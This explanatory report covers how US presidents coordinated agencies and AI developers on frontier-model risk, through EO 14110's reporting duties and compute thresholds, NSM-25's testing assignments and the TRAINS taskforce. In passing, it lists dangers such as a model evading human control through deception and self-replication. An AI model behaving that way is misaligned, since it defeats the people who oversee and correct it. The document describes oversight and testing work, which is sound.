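# How the executive branch coordinates frontier AI risk across agencies and private developers

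## How a president can organise agencies around AI risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually called developers or labs, train these models. Officials fear that a frontier model could help someone produce a biological weapon, get past a hard step in nuclear weapon design or break into computer networks. Much of the US response since 2023 has come from the president. In mid-2026, Congress was still weighing proposals on testing models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

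A president can set agencies to work on a risk without a vote in Congress, but no single body has everything the work requires. Developers have the models and the engineers who understand them, while the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous is spread across agencies. Health agencies know pathogens. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, knows how nuclear weapons work, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, knows how states attack networks. AI risk is a clear case of a problem that crosses departments. President Trump wrote in the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the memorandum that set up his system of security committees, that modern threats "often do not fit neatly into the categories" of single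 departments.

Secrecy makes the division worse. An engineer who asks a model about weapon design may have no lawful way to learn whether the answer is right, and a weapons scientist with a clearance may never have used the newest model. Developers also keep secret their training methods and the numerical weights that make up a model, and they will not share them without protection. Bringing government and developer secrets together is also risky. The Congressional Research Service warns that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could itself become a target for attackers.

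### The instruments

An executive order (EO) is a numbered, published instruction from the president to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the executive order, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), but presidents have issued them since George Washington, and their general power to do so is widely accepted. President Kennedy set the process for preparing them in *Executive Order 11030* (1962), which the National Archives publishes with later presidents' amendments. The agency that wants the order sends a draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with a letter explaining its purpose and how it relates to existing law. The draft must cite the authority for the order. The Attorney General then reviews its form and legality, the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors, and it goes to the president. If OMB or the Attorney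 General objects, the draft can go to the president only with a statement of their reasons.

Much of the coordination happens before the president signs an order. OMB shows the draft to other interested agencies. Richards, citing a scholar's interviews with former officials, reports that drafts commonly go through at least three versions and three rounds of comments. Sometimes an agency starts the process because it wants a policy that it has no power to impose on other agencies. The process is customary, so a president who skips it faces no legal consequence, and some important orders have had hardly any review.

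The Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, then publishes the order. The National Archives' *Federal Register Act* exempts orders that bind only agencies and their staff, which would cover a good deal of AI policy. However, eCFR's *Documents required to be filed for public inspection and published*, a regulation, requires publication of every executive order in the numbered series, so the public sees these orders within days. For example, Trump signed EO 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it on 5 June as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

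An executive order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, unless a court strikes it down or a later president or Congress changes it. A successor can revoke it with a new order. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that federal contractors had to post. George H. W. Bush required it in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Biden issued EO 14110 on AI in October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Congress can also repeal an order that rests on a statute, or write its terms into law so that no later president can drop them alone. Either step requires the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

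A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to defence, intelligence and related agencies. It can have the same legal effect as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which reviews presidential directives, has advised that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance rather than its title. The practical difference is in publication. Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in an explanation published by the Federation of American Scientists that a directive outside the Federal Register rules can more readily be "born classified". Many are classified, and the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) adds that the government may not release them for years or decades, if ever. But practice varies, and by the count in EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025),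 Trump had made all but one of his second-term memoranda public by October 2025.

Biden's national security memoranda are labelled NSM and Trump's are labelled NSPM. Trump restarted the numbering at 1 in his second term, so several directives now share a number, as FAS points out. Two of these memoranda bear directly on frontier AI, Biden's NSM-25 of 2024 and Trump's NSPM-11 of June 2026. A president can revoke a memorandum in the same way as an executive order. Trump's 2025 NSPM-1, on the National Security Council, revoked Biden's NSM-2 on the same subject in its last paragraph.

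Voluntary agreements have no fixed form. An agency may sign one with a single developer, or the president may sign one with several. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of promises about internal controls and outside audits. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Breaking such a promise is not in itself illegal, but a company that does so may still face consequences because, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues, these commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Administration officials followed up on the accord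 in December 2026, when they met the signatories and agreed dates for some of the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

A president can also gather officials into a White House task force through an order, a memorandum or simply an announcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives*, an older survey of the subject, includes oral directives, whose content outsiders know only from an announcement that records it. The Super Intelligence Force of October 2026 came close to being created by an oral directive. Trump announced it in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The post left the group's powers open, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* Such a group is quick to set up and easy to forget. Any legal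 power it has comes with the officials who sit on it.

### What an order can and cannot do

Most of an executive order's practical force comes from the tasks it assigns to agencies. The president sets a deadline, names a lead agency that is responsible for the result, and lists the agencies it must consult. In EO 14409, for example, Trump gave the Secretary of the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, "in consultation with" the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security. The consulted agencies can expect Treasury to hear their views, but they cannot veto its decisions. Treasury is responsible if the deadline is missed, even though the NSA and CISA know far more about software vulnerabilities. Responsibility is harder to assign when several departments share the lead,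 as they do for the order's testing provisions, because each can then wait for the others to act.

A president can also direct the use of powers that Congress has already granted, including powers over private companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president may require companies to prioritise national defence contracts and may allocate materials, services and facilities. Trump invoked the Act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and delegated the power to the Secretary of Agriculture. Biden used it in EO 14110 to impose reporting duties on AI developers.

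The president's power to act without a statute is narrow. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no power to order the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, which he had done in 1952 to keep a strike from stopping production during the Korean War. Courts have since followed the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which Richards sets out. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, expressly or by implication. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory. If he goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", because he can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any powers Congress has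 over the matter.

On this test, an order to examine models that developers hand over voluntarily is easy to defend. The legality of an order requiring developers to report on their training depends on the statute behind it. An order that banned the release of any model without a federal licence, with no statute to support it, would look much like Truman's. There is some room for argument, because courts give presidents more latitude on foreign affairs and national security, and a government lawyer would surely call a dangerous model a matter of national security. The Supreme Court gave such latitude in 2018, when it upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries. But in that case Congress had explicitly given the president broad power over entry, and the Court ruled against Truman even though he could point to a war.

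A president cannot create a regulator with new powers. He can set up a committee, staff it with serving officials and tell agencies to listen to it, but he cannot let it fine a developer or search its offices unless Congress has given someone that authority. He can also impose conditions through federal contracts, since a company that wants the government's business must accept its terms, but courts can strike those conditions down. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an executive order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

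Congress controls federal spending. When Trump told agencies in 2017 to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, another appeals court ruled that he had no spending power of his own and that Congress had not delegated any to him. Congress can also refuse to fund an order it dislikes. Franklin Roosevelt provided for a Legal Examining Unit in the civil service in 1943, and the appropriations laws of 2009 still forbade spending on it. The best-known failure is Obama's order of January 2009 to close the Guantánamo detention camp within a year. The camp stayed open, which shows, according to a congressional analysis hosted by FAS, that an order alone is not always enough, even where the president has wide latitude.

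EO 14434, which Trump signed on the same day as the accord, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. This explains the names of the newer bodies and agreements. Agencies began to change their wording, but the order puts no duty on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter, and it leaves the statutory definition of artificial intelligence unchanged, because only Congress can alter that.

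Executive orders usually end with standard clauses that set out these limits, and those in EO 14409 are typical. One preserves the authority that agencies and their heads have by law, so an agency cannot treat the order as permission to ignore its own statute. The next makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency must do the work with money that Congress has already appropriated and that the agency may lawfully spend on it. The Congressional Research Service found no specific request for clearinghouse funds in Treasury's budget for the 2027 fiscal year, and considered it unclear how the new tasks would be paid for.

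Under another clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If an agency misses its deadline, a hospital that hoped for better cyber defences or a developer that hoped for a test cannot use the order to sue. The pressure to deliver has to come from the White House, or from Congress through hearings and budgets. However, a person whom an agency harms while carrying out an order can still argue in court that the agency broke a statute, and Richards cites several such cases.

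### The White House offices and the agencies

The National Security Council (NSC) is the main body for settling disputes between departments on security questions. Congress established it in 1947 to advise the president. Under the 2025 memorandum, committees chaired by NSC staff do the daily work, mostly with assistant secretary-level officials. Harder questions go to the Deputies Committee and then to the Principals Committee, where cabinet members sit. If the Principals Committee's voting members cannot agree, the matter goes to the Council itself, which the president chairs.

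On AI, a department with a seat on the National Security Council is in a stronger position than one that needs an invitation. The secretaries of Defense, the Treasury and Energy, which looks after nuclear weapons, are permanent members. The Secretary of Commerce is not a member, although the government's main civilian centre for testing AI models is in that department. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a member only when the Council meets on homeland security, and the Director of National Intelligence attends without a vote. The National Security Advisor can invite any other senior official.

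Three other White House offices have recurring roles. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science. Its head usually also holds the title of Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, which is the title used in recent orders. The National Cyber Director advises on cybersecurity policy, and Trump's EO 14409 calls for consulting the director on most of its cyber tasks. OMB steers draft orders and prepares the president's budget, so it influences both what an order requires and whether an agency can afford to do it. Agencies, rather than these three offices, run the laboratories and do any substantial testing of models.

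| Agency | Mandate | Expertise that bears on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Measurement and technical standards, without regulatory power | Evaluation of AI models, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 |
| Defense Department (since September 2025 also Department of War) | The armed forces and military research | Military uses of AI |
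| NSA, Defense Department | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity | Network attack and defence, much of it classified |
| CISA, Department of Homeland Security | Defence of civilian federal networks and support for critical infrastructure | Software vulnerabilities and response to attacks |
| NNSA, Energy Department | The nuclear weapons stockpile | Weapon design and nuclear materials, much of it classified |
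| Department of Health and Human Services | Public health and medical research | Pathogens, outbreaks and laboratory safety |
| Treasury Department | Public finance and the stability of the financial system | Exposure of banks to cyberattack |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Coordination of the intelligence agencies | Intelligence on foreign governments and other threats |
| Justice Department | Federal criminal law and legal advice to the executive branch | Prosecution of computer crime |
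| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumer protection and competition | Investigation of companies under existing law |
| Office of Personnel Management | Federal hiring | Recruitment of technical staff |

Few agencies on this list have both the expertise to recognise AI risks and the legal power to act on them. Those that could recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen or a warhead have little authority over software companies. The FTC can investigate such companies but has no weapons scientists. NIST has the closest thing to a general testing staff but has no power to compel anyone. Presidents try to combine the agencies' expertise and authority through directives, which can be compared on five questions.

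1. Who leads? One agency may answer for the result, or several may share the task. It also matters whether the leader has the relevant knowledge or has to borrow it from agencies that it merely consults.
2. What binds the developer? It may be a statute, a contract or a signed promise, or only the wish to stay on good terms with the government.
3. Who does the technical work? A directive can name an agency that has too few people able to test a model, in which case the developer's own staff or an outside contractor may end up doing most of it.
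4. What do the public and Congress get to see? The text of a directive may be open while the tests, the thresholds and the results stay classified or commercially confidential.
5. What survives a change of president? An order can disappear on the first day of a new administration. Staff, equipment and working relations with developers sometimes last longer, and a statute lasts until Congress changes it.

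## The 2023 executive order: reporting duties for developers and tasks for agencies

President Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and covers subjects from visas to consumer fraud, but most of its provisions on frontier models are in section 4. Biden already had voluntary commitments on AI from 15 leading US companies, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Section 4.2 of the order added a legal duty to report.

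### What developers had to report

The order uses the term "dual-use foundation model" for a risky frontier model. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, including weights) and works across many contexts. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to block dangerous uses.

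Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company that was developing such a model or had shown that it intended to. The company had to describe its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to state who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and cyber defences protected them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a theft would undo most of the developer's other precautions.

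Companies also had to hand over the results of their red-team tests, in which testers act as adversaries and try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The order tied these results to testing guidance that NIST had 270 days to write. Until NIST issued the guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests, and it gave Commerce no power to stop a training run or a release.

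Biden based the reporting duties on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Executive Order 13603 had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

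### The compute thresholds

Whether a model is dangerous is hard to know before someone has trained and tested it. The amount of computation that goes into training is easier to estimate in advance, and it gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. Commerce was to set the technical conditions for reporting after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until it did so, the order's own interim thresholds applied:

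- more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train a model;
- more than 10^23 operations if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data, such as DNA;
- for a computing cluster, machines in a single data centre, linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

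training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much computation, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). The formula gives 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold. A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) trained on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10^13) needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the threshold. The developer chooses the parameter and token counts before training starts, so it can tell months ahead whether it will have to report.

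The threshold for models trained on biological data is 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the biological threshold. The same run on ordinary text would fall far below the general one. The cluster threshold roughly matches the general threshold, since a cluster running at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in about twelve days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, and at a third of it the same job would take about five weeks.

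Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. A developer with better data or methods can get more capability from the same number of operations, and a very large model may be harmless. The thresholds were also high. In September 2024, almost a year after Biden signed the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the minimum threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The duty therefore applied mainly to the next generation of models. Commerce could adjust the thresholds as the technology changed, without a new order from the president.

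Section 4.2 also dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. For this part, Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015. He told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce defined such models more precisely, the threshold was again 10^26 operations, on a cluster of the size described above.

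### How the order divided the work

Biden named who was responsible for each task in section 4 and set deadlines for most of the tasks. Some deadlines ran from the completion of an earlier task, but those in the table below ran from the day he signed the order. The 90-day deadline fell on 28 January 2024, the 180-day deadline on 27 April and the 270-day deadline on 26 July.

| Lead | Task | Deadline |
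|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through NIST, with Energy and Homeland Security | Guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing | 270 days |
| Energy | A plan for tools that test whether models produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats | 270 days |
| Agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, with CISA | Assessments of how AI could make each sector more vulnerable | 90 days, then yearly |
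| Treasury | Public report on AI-specific cyber risks for financial institutions | 150 days |
| Homeland Security, with Commerce | Safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, drawing on NIST's risk framework | 180 days |
| Defense and Homeland Security, each for its own systems | Pilot projects that use AI to find and fix flaws in government software | 180 days |
| Homeland Security, consulting Energy and the Office of Science and Technology Policy | Evaluation of how AI could help produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 180 days |
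| Office of Science and Technology Policy, consulting eight departments and offices | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days |
| Commerce, consulting State | Report on models whose weights are publicly available | 270 days |

Homeland Security handled much of the work. It collected the infrastructure assessments, wrote the guidelines that followed and ran a new advisory board of outside experts and officials. It had to rely on other agencies' expertise for much of this. The Department of Health and Human Services led none of the section 4 tasks on biology.

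Most of these tasks ended in a report, a plan or voluntary guidance. The order also set out a slow process for turning infrastructure guidance into binding rules. After Homeland Security completed its guidelines, the National Security Advisor and the director of OMB had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of them mandatory. Even if Homeland Security finished on time, that period ran until 23 December 2024, four weeks before the next inauguration. The order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulatory agencies, so Biden could only encourage them to consider similar rules.

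Biden created the White House AI Council to coordinate policy and see that agencies carried it out on time. Its chair was the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, and the order named 28 other members, including most of the cabinet, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Cyber Director. The Secretary of Commerce was also a member, but has no permanent seat on the National Security Council under Trump's 2025 memorandum. The order gave the council no budget of its own and no stated power to overrule a department, so its influence came from its chair's closeness to the president.

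The deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, convened the council on 29 January 2024, the day after the first large batch of deadlines. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), agencies reported to it that they had met all of them. Nine agencies had sent their infrastructure assessments to Homeland Security, and Commerce had proposed its rule on foreign customers of cloud companies.

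### What the agencies delivered

In July 2024, the White House announced that agencies had completed every 270-day task on schedule. In October, its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) put the total for the first year at more than one hundred actions, all completed on time.

Researchers at Stanford University independently checked the White House's claims about carrying out the order. They divided it into 150 requirements and counted one as implemented only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheets. At the 90-day mark, they could confirm 11 of the 21 requirements that were due and that the White House claimed as complete, according to *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69. Stanford HAI's *Tracking US AI Executive Order* lists 11 of the other 20 as in progress and reports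 no conclusive evidence on the remaining nine.

These figures do not show that agencies missed their deadlines, because an assessment that one department sends to another is public only if somebody publishes it, and some of these documents described weaknesses in power grids or banks. But the researchers found that few agencies gave clear and timely updates, and that the White House listed some activities that matched no requirement in the order. The trade publication MeriTalk counted nearly 30 completed directives in the January 2024 announcement, of which three were early and seven had no specific deadline. The Stanford team last updated the status of its entries in June 2024, so its tracker cannot be used to check the claims made in July and October.

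Both counts measure output, and a finished task could be small. Commerce completed its 90-day task on foreign cloud customers by proposing a rule, which would place no duty on cloud companies until it became final. Other results were more substantial. NIST and the new AI Safety Institute published guidance on generative AI and dual-use foundation models, the Energy Department used its tools to test models for nuclear risks, and Defense and Homeland Security completed their pilots on government software. By October 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release under agreements with two developers, although the order did not require developers to submit their models.

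### What companies told the Commerce Department

The Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a public event that companies would have to share their safety data "every time they train a new large language model". The White House listed the reporting duty as done, but the Stanford HAI tracker marked it as in progress because the Commerce Department did not name the companies.

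By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had notified Commerce of the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they owned. The public knows only these categories, not the details the companies reported. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing information of this kind unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests were any good, or whether an official had acted on a worrying result.

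The survey was a pilot, and on 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make reporting routine. The bureau explained in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) that it wanted to understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau each quarter if it had passed the threshold for a training run or a computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would still have to confirm this for the next seven quarters.

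The bureau kept the training threshold at 10^26 operations and left biological models to a separate survey. In its definition of a cluster, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that respondents would together spend about 5,000 hours a year answering. For 15 companies, that averages about 330 hours each, a small burden for firms of this size. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* that failure to comply would carry a risk of civil and criminal penalties.

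### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Stanford HAI tracker noted that companies, lobbyists and members of Congress objected to this use of the Act. The legal objection is that Congress passed the Act in 1950 so that the country could produce what it needed for its defence, and a red-team report on a commercial chatbot is not a military supply. If the government can demand safety data from any industry whose products the armed forces might one day buy, the Act has hardly any limit. Congress had not passed a law on testing frontier models, and on this view Biden was using an old production statute to bypass Congress.

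The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its use of the Defense Production Act in the Federal Register when it proposed the reporting rule. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security, and it links the competitiveness of American industry to defence. The bureau argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know who could supply advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure against attack. It added that industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

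The first part of this argument is stronger than the last. A buyer of military equipment has reason to ask whether a component works and whether an enemy could tamper with it. The risk that a terrorist might use a chatbot to make a pathogen was one of the main reasons for the order, and it is a serious public danger, but it has less to do with the capacity of American industry. The reporting duty was also broader than the bureau's industrial surveys, which usually ask about employment, supply chains and finances. The proposal called for continuing reports on future plans and safety tests. In the duty's favour, section 705 is broadly worded and the bureau had long experience of compulsory surveys. Under the test from the steel seizure case, Biden's position would have been strong if a court had accepted that reading of the statute, and much weaker if it had not. Trump revoked the order before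 any court had ruled.

Critics also raised the practical objection that disclosing training plans and security measures would expose a company's most valuable secrets. The bureau agreed that the information was extremely sensitive, pointed to the Act's confidentiality rules, and asked for comments on how to store the data. Critics also worried that reporting could grow into a licensing system. The order gave some grounds for this worry because it asked Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating or overseeing the training and release of models that posed weapons risks. But the reporting duty left every decision about training and release with the developer. It also applied to few companies, which made it hard to argue that it would hold back small competitors.

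### Revocation and what remained

Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so in paragraph (ggg) of EO 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, according to notes to the US Code reprinted by CustomsMobile. The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports and removed the legal basis of the White House AI Council. It did not automatically cancel everything agencies had done under the order.

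Three days later, Trump signed EO 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It called for a new AI action plan and told three White House advisers, on science and technology, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security, to review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The White House does not seem to have published a single list of the results, so other evidence is needed to establish what happened to the main products of Biden's order.

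The reporting system did not last. The proposed rule cited EO 14110 among its authorities, and no final version seems to have followed. The power to require such reports survived because it came from the Defense Production Act and EO 13603. As long as the Act stays in force, a later president could order a similar survey without new legislation. Stanford HAI records that OMB's 2024 memorandum on how agencies should manage their own use of AI is also no longer in effect.

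The order's products lasted better when they had their own institutional or legal basis. The AI Safety Institute survived in the Commerce Department as CAISI. NIST's guidance had always been voluntary, so it could remain useful to developers without the order. The 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which Biden's order had directed officials to draft, was a separate directive and remained in force after the order was revoked. The Department of Health and Human Services had completed a rule on transparency for algorithms in certified health software, which the White House counted among the order's achievements. An agency normally needs a new rulemaking to undo a final rule, so this one was better protected than the reporting rule.

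In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, Commerce used the same kind of compute threshold as the 2023 order to decide which model weights needed export controls, as the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Congressional Research Service considers that some agency tasks in Trump's EO 14409 of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's order, although the emphasis has moved from making AI safe to protecting it and other systems from attack. EO 14409 does not revive the reporting duty, and it lets developers choose whether to have the government examine their models.

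## The national security memoranda of 2024 and 2026 and the TRAINS task force

The reporting duties in EO 14110 gave the Commerce Department information from developers but did not settle which agency should test frontier models for which dangers. Biden assigned this testing in Section 3.3 of NSM-25, which he signed on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the presidential election. The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers subjects from visas to military procurement, and a classified annex deals with more sensitive matters, including adversaries' use of AI.

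### Testing by type of danger

Biden made the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) the government's primary point of contact for developers on testing. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomy (how far a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own). He assigned tests for nuclear risk, including unclassified ones, to the Energy Department. Agencies with classified knowledge would add classified tests in their own fields.

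| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadline for the classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | AI Safety Institute | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Testing capability within 120 days (21 February 2025) |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Testing capability within 120 days (21 February 2025), first evaluations within 180 days (22 April 2025) |
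| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | No permanent lead; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to write a roadmap | Roadmap within 210 days (22 May 2025), Energy pilot project within 270 days (21 July 2025) |
| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | None named | None |

The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if developers cooperated. In the same period it had to publish guidance for developers on measuring and managing these risks.

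The NSA's AI Security Center had to assess how much the misuse of a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. It also helped publish unclassified guidance on weaknesses in AI systems.

Biden's instructions on nuclear risk were the most detailed. They required NNSA to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, with regularly updated automated question sets and an interface for human experts to probe a model. NNSA had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving the model at the right classification level. Where appropriate, it would also test a version it had trained further or otherwise modified, since a thief or a hostile state could make similar changes.

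The arrangement for chemical and biological weapons was much less settled. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had to consult the Defense Department and write a roadmap for how classified tests might work, while Homeland Security advised on whether proposed tests were feasible and what their results meant. The roadmap also had to include safeguards against the tests being mistaken for weapons development. Checking whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work can look much like a weapons programme. The Department of Health and Human Services had no named role in the classified tests, but it was among the agencies told to support better screening of DNA orders and of biological research done on computers.

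Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office. He left NSM-25 in place for more than sixteen months, so his officials inherited the testing tasks. Outsiders can hardly judge how fully they completed those tasks. The institute and the Energy Department each had to report to the president every year on their findings and the quality of their methods, but Biden did not require them to publish the reports.

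NSM-25 also required any agency that ran or paid for a safety test to send the results to the institute within 30 days of finishing, as far as the rules on classified and controlled information allowed. If the institute or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations, so the developer would deal with one office even when the NSA had run the test.

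For the government's own use of AI, Biden created a separate body, the AI National Security Coordination Group. The chief AI officers of eleven departments and agencies had 45 days, until 8 December 2024, to form it. They came from State, Defense, Justice, Energy, Homeland Security, OMB, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the CIA, the NSA and two other intelligence agencies. The Defense and ODNI officers co-chaired the group. It was to align agencies' rules on buying, approving, evaluating and using AI on national security systems, set up a committee on hiring, and report every year for at least five years. Commerce, NIST's parent department, was not a founding member, though its chief AI officer could join if the department sat on the Committee on National Security Systems. The group therefore did little to connect NIST's testers with the agencies that held classified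 information.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, less than a month after Biden signed NSM-25, the U.S. AI Safety Institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The memorandum does not name the taskforce, but NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way to put the memorandum's approach into practice.

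The institute chaired the task force. The first members were:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency in the Department of Health and Human Services.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which design and maintain nuclear weapons, and Pacific Northwest, which announced its membership in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). The members agreed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks and to conduct joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks,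 critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

This membership filled some gaps in NSM-25 by bringing in health researchers and giving specialists from different agencies a place to compare methods before each built its own tests. But the chair came from a small institute that could not order the NSA or a weapons laboratory to share staff or results, so the task force depended on its members' willingness to contribute.

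The task force kept its name when the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. On 4 May 2026, NIST added a note to the original announcement saying that TRAINS had continued to expand under CAISI and included participants from more than ten agencies. The next day, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described TRAINS as a group through which evaluators from across government regularly gave feedback on tests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported the same role. TRAINS does not seem to have published a report or benchmark under its own name, so its contribution to any particular test is unknown.

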